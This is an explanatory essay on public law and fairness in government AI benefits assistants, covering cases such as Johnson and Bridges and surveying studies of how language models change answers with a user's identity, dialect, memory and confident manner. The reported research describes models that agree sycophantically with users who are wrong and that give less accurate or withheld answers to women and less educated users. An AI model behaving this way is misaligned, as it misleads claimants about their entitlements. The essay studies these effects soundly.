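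Her school paid her on the last working day of the month. When a weekend or bank holiday brought payday forward, two paydays could fall in one period and none in the next. In 2018, someone with her dates received wages on 28 February and, because of Good Friday, on 29 March. Both fell in the same period, so the software treated her as though her earnings had doubled in that period and fallen to nothing in the next.

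Johnson lost money overall because she could not use her work allowance in a period without wages. The allowance was the amount a claimant with children could then earn before the benefit fell by 63p for each further pound. For these women it was £192 a month in 2018, according to the judgment. On wages of £472, two ordinary months would reduce Johnson's benefit by 63% of £280 each time, or £352.80 altogether. Two pay packets in one period and none in the other reduced it by 63% of £752, or £473.76, so she lost £120.96. She had four periods without wages in 2018 and lost about £484 in total, close to her own estimate of £500 a year.

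The swings caused further harm. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, received awards ranging from £55 to more than £1,000. She fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and used food banks. Claire Woods turned down a promotion and later took a secretarial job at a livestock auction, partly because it paid wages in the first week of the month. Her sister claimed the same benefit with periods starting on the 15th and did not have this problem.

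The department's barrister accepted that the result was arbitrary and that no policy required it. Its main defence was the need for automation. The computer system had cost £1.3 billion, and an official said that changing the calculation would cost at least £7.35 million. Correcting a case by hand would take staff an hour and a half. A lower court had tried to help the women by reading the regulations flexibly, so that wages could count towards the month in which they were earned. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading because software that serves millions of people needs clear inputs. But it held that the minister's refusal to add an exception was irrational. Lady Justice Rose pointed out that anyone can work out weekends and bank holidays years in advance, and that ministers had amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". Possibly 85,000 claimants had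 the same problem. In October 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions laid new regulations that let it move a pay packet to a different assessment period.

Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* describes the case as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives. Sales concludes from the case that courts are unlikely to put algorithmic efficiency above individual claimants' rights. That may be too hopeful, because the same court refused to extend the decision a year later.

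In *Pantellerisco v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the claimant, Sharon Pantellerisco, cared for her grandmother for 16 hours a week at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour. A full month's pay would have exempted her from the benefit cap, a limit on a household's total benefits. But her employer paid her every four weeks, so in 11 months of the year she received £525.44 instead of the required £569.23, and she lost about £490 in each of those months. The High Court followed *Johnson* and ruled for her. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2021, and Lord Justice Underhill wrote that courts cannot judge such schemes "by the standard of perfection". Ministers had deliberately based the scheme on money received in a calendar month, both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations, and the department had shown a real risk that an exception would make its assessments less reliable.

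Pantellerisco lost far more money than Johnson. The difference was that the government had chosen the principle that caused her loss and could defend it, whereas Johnson's loss was an accident of banking dates. When a language model gives a worse answer because of a claimant's wording, nobody has chosen that result, which makes it hard to defend. The claimant would still have to prove that their wording caused the worse answer, and the threshold for irrationality is very high.

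### Discrimination and the duty to adjust

Discrimination law gives stronger protection against some differences. Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and a good motive is no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James had to pay while his wife swam free, although both were 61. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, because pension age was a criterion based on sex. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rule by replacing a protected characteristic with a criterion that matches it exactly.

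Direct discrimination also covers treatment based on a mistaken belief about someone. If an assistant gives a user a worse answer because the model inferred that she is Muslim, she may have a claim even if the inference is wrong. British courts do not yet appear to have decided whether a correlation inside a language model counts as treatment "because of" religion or race. An agency can justify direct discrimination in its services only if the characteristic is age or a specific statutory exception applies.

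Most problems with assistants are likely to involve indirect discrimination. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, uses the term proxy discrimination for systems that process apparently neutral data that already reflects inequality. One of her examples is a prototype that the Austrian employment agency built to predict jobseekers' prospects, which researchers found discriminated against single mothers and people with a migration background, among others. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants failed a promotion test at disproportionate rates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that claimants had to prove the disadvantage but not its cause. The ruling matters for language models because even their developers may be unable to say why one style of writing gets a worse answer. An agency can still defend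 the practice if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

The US Constitution offers less protection. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), anyone alleging unconstitutional race discrimination has had to prove a discriminatory purpose. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, but after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) individuals cannot sue under it over unintended effects. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against such effects. If an agency has made a decision, an American who gets worse answers because of her dialect may therefore do better to argue that the decision was arbitrary.

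Disability law sometimes requires personalisation. If a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, a British public body must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage and cannot charge them for those steps. Service providers must plan for such adjustments in advance rather than wait for a complaint. For an assistant, the steps could include text that works with a screen reader, more time before a session expires, simpler wording or quick access to a person. The agency can offer these options to everyone and record a preference when a user asks it to, so it does not need to infer who is disabled.

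### *Bridges* and the duty to find out

British public bodies also have to think about discrimination before it happens. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, published guidance on how the duty applies to AI in *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022). The guidance is for staff who buy, commission or adapt AI as well as those who build it. The EHRC accepts that software is likely to decide more consistently than people given the same information, but warns that it can also deepen inequality.

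The main case on the duty and automated systems is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force used cameras on vans and poles, with software that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of several hundred people. If the software found a likely match, an officer compared the two images and decided whether to act. The system may have scanned 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments between 2017 and 2019, almost all of them the faces of people who were not on any watchlist.

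Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was within about ten feet of a police van on a Cardiff shopping street on 21 December 2017. The following March, he was outside a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, and the software would have deleted his image almost at once. He argued that the police had breached his right to privacy, data protection law and the equality duty. He lost in the High Court but won on three of five grounds on appeal.

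On one of these grounds, the Court of Appeal held that officers had too much discretion for an interference with privacy to be lawful, because they had no clear guidance on where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. An agency therefore needs a clear enough policy when its staff intrude on people's private lives (*Bridges*), but it must not follow a policy blindly (*British Oxygen*). The police's data protection assessment also failed, because it assumed that privacy had not been infringed. The court rejected the argument that scanning Bridges's face had been disproportionate.

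Agencies are likely to repeat the arguments that the police made about the equality duty. The police pointed out that an officer checked each match. The Court of Appeal replied that people also make mistakes, especially in recognising strangers, and that the check did not help the police find out whether the software was biased. The police also argued that the system was only on trial, but the court thought this made it even more important to gather information before or during the trial.

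A police constable had reviewed 290 alerts and reported no bias. Of the alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of those for women, although two women on the watchlists with unusually generic features accounted for some of the false alerts for women. He did not know the sex or ethnicity of the people who had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system had deleted their data to protect their privacy. Without that information, his figures could not show whether the software was biased. GOV.UK Chat has a similar difficulty, since it filters out personal details that could help show which groups get worse answers. An agency in this position needs other evidence, such as tests with invented users.

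Finally, the supplier said that it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but it would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. The court found the refusal understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty to a company. The police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. Before signing the contract, a buyer of an AI assistant should therefore secure the right to test it.

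Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, present *Bridges* as a question about whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing and proof. The court put much of that burden on the government. Bridges had to show only that the police had not made reasonable enquiries, so he won without clear evidence that the software was biased. But the equality duty concerns process, and the court granted only a declaration. An agency that investigates properly, finds a disadvantage and decides to continue may satisfy the duty, though it could still face a claim for indirect discrimination.

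### A working test

Three questions will sort most of the differences an assistant can produce.

1. Does the governing rule make the attribute relevant?
2. Does the difference affect entitlement, burden or only presentation?
3. If the difference puts a protected group at a disadvantage, can the agency justify it?

To answer the first question, the designer needs to name the rule that makes the attribute relevant. Savings are relevant to Universal Credit under its regulations. A claimant's disability may be irrelevant to how much she gets but still relevant, under the Equality Act, to how the agency should write to her. Where officials have discretion, more facts are relevant, and nobody can list them all in advance. If no rule makes an attribute relevant, it must not affect the result.

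Entitlement covers whether people get something, how much and from what date. Burden covers what they have to do to get it, such as attending an interview or finding old payslips. Presentation covers wording, length, tone, language and format. If two users who followed their answers exactly would make different claims, or would claim on different days or with different documents, the answers differ in more than presentation.

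The third question applies even when the attribute is relevant and the difference looks minor. The agency has to identify its aim, consider whether a less harmful method would achieve it, and keep evidence of both. If the difference is direct discrimination, the agency normally cannot justify it in law.

| Difference | Relevant attribute | What it affects | Result under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
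| Language level | A stated preference or a disability | Presentation, if every condition and deadline remains | Lawful, and sometimes a required adjustment. Unlawful if the simpler version leaves out a route to payment |
| Translation | The language the user chooses | Presentation, if the translation is accurate and prompt | Lawful. The agency should check quality in each language |
| Reminders | A deadline, a request, or a record of missed appointments | Burden, and entitlement if missing the date ends a claim | Lawful if based on recorded facts. Safer to offer to everyone who faces the same penalty |
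| Mention of extra benefits | The facts that might qualify the user | Entitlement in practice | People with the same facts should hear of the same benefits |
| Requests for evidence | A specific gap or conflict in the evidence | Burden | Lawful if the agency can name the gap. Unlawful if the reason is the claimant's writing style |
| Referral for fraud checks | Evidence that bears on the claim, such as undeclared wages | Burden, and entitlement if payments stop | Lawful only with relevant, tested criteria and a check on which groups they affect |

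Designers are most likely to misjudge mentions of extra benefits, because these look like friendly additions to an answer. Suppose an assistant mentions Carer's Allowance to users who write "I'm a carer" but not to users in the same situation who write "I look after my mum all day". The assistant should ask the second group how many hours they spend caring and which benefits their mothers receive, because eligibility depends on both.

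Fraud referrals can do the most damage. Xenidis notes that European welfare agencies increasingly use software to predict fraud, and that the factors it uses can reflect old stereotypes about people in poverty. Campaigners have challenged the French family benefits agency's system before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, alleging discrimination on grounds including sex, family status, age and disability. In the Netherlands, parents whom a system had wrongly marked as likely fraudsters struggled to find out why. Agencies may investigate some claims and not others. A mismatch between payroll data and declared wages is a good reason to investigate a claim, but an assistant's description of the claimant as "evasive" is not.

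Xenidis suggests that chatbots can also discriminate, but probably with less harm than systems for surveillance or fraud detection. This is plausible for a single answer. But a person eventually finds out about a fraud referral, while someone who never hears about a benefit may go without it for years.

### The case for personalised law

Under the working test, the legal rule stays the same for everyone, and only its application and explanation vary. In *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat, law professors at Chicago and Tel Aviv, propose varying the rule too. They imagine algorithms using personal data to set each person's speed limit, drinking age, consumer rights and inheritance rules. They argue that any uniform rule is too strict for some people and too lax for others. A safe driver has to keep to a limit meant for worse drivers, and careful shoppers help pay for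 protections they don't need. In their view, a uniform rule can itself be unequal because it treats different people as if they were the same.

Their argument is most persuasive on information. Nobody reads every warning the law requires, so they would give each person the warnings that matter to that person. A benefits assistant could do this within existing law. A self-employed parent needs to know how to report irregular income and childcare costs, but doesn't need to read ten exceptions for students and prisoners. This would also reduce the problem Blank and Osofsky describe, where official guidance leaves out exceptions to stay simple.

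The objections are stronger when the rule itself differs from person to person. People need to know the law before they act, and many work out what they are owed by comparing their case with a neighbour's, which would no longer help. They would also have reasons to manipulate their data. A claimant who learned that good budgeting led to a smaller grant might stop budgeting well, or conceal that they do. The state would have to collect far more information about everyone. Removing race from the inputs would still leave postcodes and spending habits that correlate with it.

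In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordás (2024) criticises digital government for treating citizens as data points. But she rejects individual exceptions as the general remedy because they conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. She thinks tailor-made solutions should remain "exceptional and proportionate".

Benefits law already personalises awards. Universal Credit, for example, varies with a claimant's rent, children, health, savings and wages. But those variables appear in legislation, where claimants can read them and courts can review them. An agency that let an assistant add other variables would be making law without authority. If the savings limit is £16,000, the assistant may not apply a limit of £17,000, whatever data it has about a claimant's thrift.

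### People without the assistant and people with their own

An assistant that treats all its users equally can still produce unequal treatment if only some people can use it. People without a smartphone cannot ask GOV.UK Chat questions, so they have to find the right guidance and work out how it applies to them. Ranchordás points out that government counters are disappearing and that many people cannot manage digital bureaucracy without help. She adds that in most countries many people fail to claim benefits they are entitled to or make mistakes when they try.

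An extra service is not unlawful merely because some people cannot use it, since any telephone line or office also excludes somebody. The legal risk depends on what users gain. A quicker route to the same page is only a convenience, but if app users regularly learn about benefits that other people miss, older and disabled people without smartphones could argue indirect discrimination. An agency might justify the gap during a short trial, but the justification would weaken as the trial went on and as the agency closed other channels. One remedy is to give telephone and counter staff the same assistant, so that callers hear about the same benefits as app users. An enquiry by phone should also protect the date of a claim, just as an enquiry in the app does.

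Some people will have more help than the state provides, because private AI agents can already fill in forms and answer official letters. People who can pay for good agents may get more from government. In *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Jordan compares these agents to Brazil's *despachantes*, intermediaries whom middle-class people hire to deal with the bureaucracy, and to accountants who log in to tax websites with their clients' passwords. If governments ban or ignore these agents, Jordan expects suppliers to operate in a legal grey area and charge prices that only wealthier people can afford.

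The essay proposes a limited power of attorney that would let approved agents sign for a user in specified services. Government would pay the companies a fixed fee for each completed application and offer a public agent from the start. Jordan admits that a slow approval process could leave ordinary people with poor agents while richer people bought better, unapproved ones, and that a lax process could admit fraudsters. The forecast relies on analogies with existing intermediaries rather than measurements of how agents have affected benefit claims. Its direction is still plausible, because people with accountants and lawyers already do better in complicated systems.

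Agents could distort decisions in two ways. They can apply faster, which matters wherever an agency gives out appointments or a limited fund in order of application. The agency can remove that advantage by setting a deadline and then holding a lottery or ranking applicants by need. Agents can also write better, and an official, or an assistant working for one, may mistake polished writing for credibility. To address this, the agency can ask everyone the same specific questions. A parent with a paid agent and a parent typing alone on a phone can both say whether anyone else could have looked after the child that morning.

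## How an assistant's answers change with the person asking

A parent with a paid agent and a parent typing alone will send an assistant different text about the same events. Since 2024, researchers have run many experiments to measure whether such differences change the assistant's answer. Almost all tested general-purpose language models without the retrieval, filters and standing instructions that a government adds. An agency can therefore learn from the results what its safeguards have to handle, but not how often a finished service goes wrong.

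### Five routes to a different answer

Some users describe themselves, for example by writing "I left school at 16". Developers train models to be careful with sensitive subjects, so a label such as "Black" or "Muslim" can make a model cautious even when the question is harmless.

Other users never mention a trait, but the model infers one from their wording or choice of subject. Memory is a third way that information about a user can affect an answer. The software usually stores only a summary, so the answer can depend on what the summary includes and how it is worded.

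The fourth route is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. Two claimants in the same circumstances might ask "I'm entitled to this, aren't I?" and "I don't suppose I'd get anything?" A sycophantic model tends to answer yes to the first and no to the second.

Finally, an assistant's answers can vary by chance, even when the same person repeats the same question. Researchers need to measure this variation before they can attribute any other difference to the user.

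Developers replace their models every few months, so the age of the evidence matters. The table shows which models researchers used in the experiments that most closely resemble a government enquiry.

| Effect | Models | Age in December 2026 | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation that carries signs of identity | Llama3 70B, Qwen3 32B | Old, and small by current standards | US benefit eligibility |
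| Stated identity compared with dialect | Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-VL 8B | Old and small | Completing sentences on sensitive topics |
| Sycophancy from a stored profile | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and 11 others | Recent, but superseded | Replying to doubtful claims |
| Run-to-run variation | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and others | Current or nearly so | Applying written rules, reading contracts |

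### An experiment on benefit eligibility

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested language models on eligibility questions in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. Earlier researchers had recovered a writer's age and gender from a model's internal activity while it processed the text. The three Oxford researchers wanted to know whether such information also changes the model's answers.

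The study used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants had recorded their gender, ethnicity, age, religion, education, and where they were born and lived. The researchers placed each conversation before a new factual question, as though the same user had gone on to ask it, and kept the question's wording the same for every user. They gave every combination of conversation and question to two models that anyone can download, Llama3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion.

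The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, politically charged facts, starting salaries and American government benefits. The benefits set had 100 questions, one from an eligible person and one from an ineligible person for each of 50 benefits. In one, a member of an American Indian tribe with limited income and resources asks about a named assistance programme. On every topic except salaries, the models had to answer yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to each word. These probabilities can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.

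For each question, they then compared groups of users, controlling for the type of conversation and, in most comparisons, for other characteristics. They called a question "sensitive" to a group if its members got a significantly different result from a reference group, such as men or White users.

Both models, Llama3 and Qwen3, were sensitive to the user's identity in all five subjects. In some subjects, answers to more than half the questions differed detectably between Black and White users, or between women and men. For non-binary users, the share was around 10% to 20%. Answers also changed with age, religion and region. Qwen3 was much more sensitive than Llama3 on questions about benefits.

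Some of the shifts ran consistently in one direction. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible for benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility. They were less likely to advise older people to see a doctor about the same symptoms. They also recommended lower salaries to non-White users for the same job and qualifications. On legal questions, the two models tended to favour opposite groups, so an agency that switched from one to the other might only change which group gets the worse answers.

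### How large the shifts are

Kearney and colleagues detected a difference on more than half the questions, but with thousands of conversations per question, a study can detect very small differences. They measure the average shifts in log-odds, a unit that needs some explanation.

The log-odds of a "yes" are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Adding 0.05 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability of yes to about 51%, and a 90% probability to about 90.4%. The main chart for gender and ethnicity plots the benefits results on a scale that extends to roughly −0.05, so the average shifts are about this size. The largest average difference in salary was just over $400 a year.

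A shift of one percentage point can still affect many people. Suppose 100,000 women ask a question on which the model is evenly balanced, and it picks its answer in proportion to the probabilities. A shift of 0.05 against them would produce about 1,250 extra refusals, and no woman could prove that hers was one of them. The averages may also hide larger shifts on single questions, because a shift towards yes on one benefit cancels a shift towards no on another.

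The shares of sensitive questions in the medical and legal sets are probably too high for ordinary questions. The researchers varied details such as how long a symptom had lasted or which city the user lived in, and deliberately picked the versions on which each model was least sure. A model that is unsure is easier to sway. The researchers did not select the benefits questions this way. The threshold for significance (p < 0.05) would also flag about 5% of questions by chance for each group, even if identity had no effect. Chance can't explain a share above 50%, but it could account for a good part of the lowest figures for non-binary users. However, the researchers counted a question as unaffected if the model's answers hardly varied, which makes their figures more conservative.

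The cause of the shifts is also unclear. PRISM's organisers had asked many participants to discuss their values or something controversial, and some may have stated their identity outright. The models could have reacted to these topics or statements as well as to style. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the results don't isolate the effect of African American speech. Some of the benefits questions used the phrase "limited income" without giving a figure, so the models had to guess, which a well-designed service would not require.

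The study shows that irrelevant personal information can change a model's answer about eligibility, even though nobody designed the model to use it. It is weak evidence of how large the effect is in current services, because Llama3 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, and both are smaller than the models that now run services such as GOV.UK Chat. Nobody appears to have published the same benefits test on a current frontier model.

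### Names, labels and dialect

In 2024 OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses to users whose names suggested different genders or ethnic backgrounds. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that gender bias was highest, at 2%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Newer models generally did better. Ethnic bias appeared in between 0.1% and 1% of responses, depending on the task. ChatGPT's memory feature seemed to increase gender bias, a problem that later researchers examined more closely.

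OpenAI still uses a version of the test. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, describes more than 600 conversations in which a user gives a name such as Brian or Ashley and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." Another model, GPT-4o, checks whether the two replies differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate everyday bias. The published measure covers only male and female names. It counts only harmful stereotypes, so an assistant that gave Ashley the wrong savings limit in neutral language would probably pass.

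*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short user biography before each question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model all answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users, the group most likely to need a benefits assistant. The results may not apply to assistants in use today, because all three models are at least two years old and people rarely introduce themselves with a biography.

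Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models respond when users state their identity and when they only write in a dialect associated with it. They asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In one version, the user stated an identity, for instance "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In another, the user stated no identity but wrote the request in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Including a control in standard English, the models produced more than 24,000 responses.

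When users stated that they were Black, the models refused more often and their completions differed more from the original Wikipedia text. When users wrote in dialect, the models almost never refused, and their completions were slightly closer to the original than those for standard English. But the dialect users also received more negative content, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training has taught the models to react to particular words, and that the dialect messages don't contain them.

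The researchers represented each dialect in this experiment with a single rewritten instruction, which they drafted with a language model's help and checked against linguistic guidelines. A real claimant's writing would vary more. The result still shows that a test which only inserts labels such as "I am Black" can get the direction of an effect wrong.

A model can answer dialect speakers readily and still associate them with negative traits. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) measured how strongly ten models from American, European, Middle Eastern and East Asian developers associated negative adjectives with speakers of different kinds of English, imagined as neighbours, roommates or tenants. Nine of the ten models showed raised negative associations for AAVE speakers as neighbours, and all ten did for AAVE speakers as roommates. Another variety of English produced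 no such effect in either setting, so the models were not simply reacting to anything unusual.

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of bias. A model can answer an AAVE speaker more readily and still associate the speaker with worse adjectives. For an assistant that serves the public, the more urgent risk is that it refuses to answer or leaves out a condition. The adjectives matter more in an assistant that describes claimants to officials, because a word such as "evasive" in a summary may influence the official who reads it.

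### What memory adds

An assistant with memory can collect personal details that a user has tried to withhold. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), participants used an assistant over 30 sessions and were told not to state any of eight personal attributes. By the end, three to six of the eight could be correctly inferred from the conversations, mostly from sessions in which the assistant had access to its memory. In those sessions, the assistant also mentioned such attributes about four times as often as in sessions without it. Participants usually did not correct what it said about them.

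That last result is awkward for public bodies, which may argue that users can see and correct what an assistant has inferred about them. People often don't challenge a remark when they are busy with something else. If the software then stores the exchange, the assistant's guess can look like something the user confirmed.

A stored profile can change an assistant's answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models user profiles and tested how well they understood emotions in described situations, where the right answer was the same for every user. It reports that performance changed significantly in 11 of the 15. Several of the stronger models performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users who faced economic or social barriers, and the disadvantaged profiles caused more answers to change. The test did not cover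 benefits law, but officials do have to interpret emotional situations when they judge whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

Personalisation can also make factual answers wrong. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) documents models that answered in line with a user's history instead of the truth. An assistant might similarly give the rules for self-employed people to a jobseeker who had discussed self-employment for weeks but then taken a job with an employer.

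### Agreement with the user

Agreement is a problem only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment so far to separate agreement with users who are wrong from agreement with users who are right. The Meta team wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreement, each tailored to one of 953 invented people, and labelled every claim in advance as, for example, false, contested or impossible to verify. Another model then graded the replies and counted "inappropriate agreement", meaning replies that failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. In two checks, the grader matched about 92% and 93% of human judgments.

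The researchers put the messages to 14 models, with and without extra context. A one-paragraph profile of the person asking, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The length of the input did not explain the increase, since a long, unrelated conversation about science and coding reduced agreement by 1.45 points. Conversations with personal content raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different person.

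The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, but it was still harmful. The average increase was almost the same for medium-stakes and high-stakes claims.

The user's manner mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. An assistant that did the same with benefits questions would be more likely to agree with a confident claimant who wrongly believes they qualify, which could lead to an overpayment. It could also agree with someone who is wrongly sure that they qualify for nothing. The experiment did not test this second case on benefits, but the mistake would be harder to detect because the person would not apply.

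All these messages were temptations, so the percentages do not predict how often a government assistant would give in. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Without any profile, rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so the choice of model can matter far more than whether a profile is added.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined a common explanation for flattering answers, which is that people prefer them and developers train models on those preferences. In three large collections of human choices between answers, the preferred answer was only slightly more agreeable on average, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that difference came from cases in which agreement was appropriate.

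Instructions to an automated grader had a more consistent effect. The researchers asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and one set rewarded answers for avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model using criteria that either stressed or suppressed each of 20 values. Stressing a value led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it in all 20 pairs, by 2.95 points on average. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, but an agency that asks a supplier for a warm and supportive assistant should consider this result.

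Results from real users are less uniform. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's chat history, and checked whether the replies acknowledged any fault on the user's part. A memory profile drawn from the history increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

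The result for GPT-5.1 seems to conflict with the Meta experiment, in which every model became more agreeable, including the slightly newer GPT-5.2. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and an experiment with 38 people could miss an effect that thousands of targeted messages would reveal. For now, the evidence suggests that profiles often increase sycophancy and that some models resist this effect well, but it does not show that newer models generally do.

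How an assistant's memory is built also affects its answers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with simply giving the model the earlier chat. Across five models, the memory systems produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember. One remedy the researchers propose is to store the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. This suggests that extraction may keep a user's mistaken belief but lose the correction that followed it.

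### The same question twice

Answers to legal questions can also vary by chance. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised the facts and arguments of 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models which side should win. They put each question to each model 20 times in identical words, with the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each fragment of text, set to zero.

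Claude 3.5 changed sides at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. This is probably because suppliers spread requests over many machines, and tiny differences in the order of calculations or the rounding of numbers can change the answer when the choice is close. A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers found none of the analyses unsound. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments, so an official reading one of them could not tell that the next might reach the opposite conclusion.

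These were hard cases on which judges had disagreed, and all three models are now old. Later experiments suggest that some newer models answer more consistently when the same request is repeated. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether contracts supported particular statements, such as ones about copying confidential information. In one part of the study, they sent each of 30 requests 12 times without changing it. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times for all 30 requests, Claude Sonnet 5 for 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra for 24.

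The researchers then varied the request slightly without changing the contract or the statement. In some versions, the model could see other questions about the same contract or had to answer them too. The number of completely stable answers fell to 27 for Gemini, 23 for Claude and 22 for GPT-5.6 Terra. This was hardly visible in overall accuracy, which stayed the same for Gemini and rose for Claude. An agency that monitors only average accuracy could therefore fail to notice that different claimants are getting the wrong answers.

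Stable answers can also be wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered 28 of 30 questions the same way in every variation and repeat, but six of those 28 answers were incorrect.

Fixing the model version and the temperature doesn't remove the variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each at temperature zero. The model changed its verdict at least once on ten of the pairs. On those ten, two runs picked at random disagreed about a third of the time. The changes were concentrated in close calls, which in benefits work are often the cases where officials most want help.

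Rewording an instruction can also change a model's answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) had 25 models judge 880 items under two instructions that meant the same thing. It first measured how often each model agreed with itself on identical wording, then counted only the extra disagreement when the wording changed. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. When one model ran inside agent software, it became so inconsistent, even on identical wording, that the effect of rewording appeared smaller. A tester who ignores run-to-run variation can therefore miss a real difference as well as report a false one.

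Assistants show the same weakness when asked what legal words mean. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that newer models' judgments about ordinary meaning changed with the wording of the prompt, that about a fifth of the answers were wrong, and that there was no reliable indication of how confident the model was.

The task closest to a benefits official's work is applying a written rule to an untidy account of the facts. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models judged Korean support conversations against written rules. Researchers measured how well each model agreed with itself over three identical requests, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.97 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.74. Models from different companies agreed with one another less, at 0.71 when the rules were in English and 0.55 when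 they were in Korean. Asking for a written reason before the verdict raised both figures but left a gap between the languages.

In 36 of the conversations, the client described a situation covered by an exception without stating it directly. Depending on the model, between 43% and 92% of verdicts took the client's words literally. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 65% of verdicts when the rules were in English and 78% when they were in Korean. A claimant who writes "kid sick couldnt come" also leaves the exception unstated, because she doesn't say that nobody else could look after the child. Whether an assistant raises that possibility may depend on which model her agency bought and which language it wrote the rules in.

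## Writing the specification

An agency writes only some of the rules its assistant works under. The company that developed the model has already trained it to follow the company's rules, the purchase contract may add others, and the agency adds its own standing instructions. Together these rules and instructions form the specification, the written statement of how the assistant should behave.

Developers in several countries now publish their part of the specification. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on writing such documents, offers some of its own, and lists eight open problems.

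### Whose instructions prevail

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no message to the model can override them. System rules, which OpenAI can vary between products, come second, followed by instructions from developers and then instructions from users. A developer here is a customer, such as a benefits agency, that builds an application on the model. Guidelines come last and are defaults that the model may drop without being asked. OpenAI issued a new version on 29 October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

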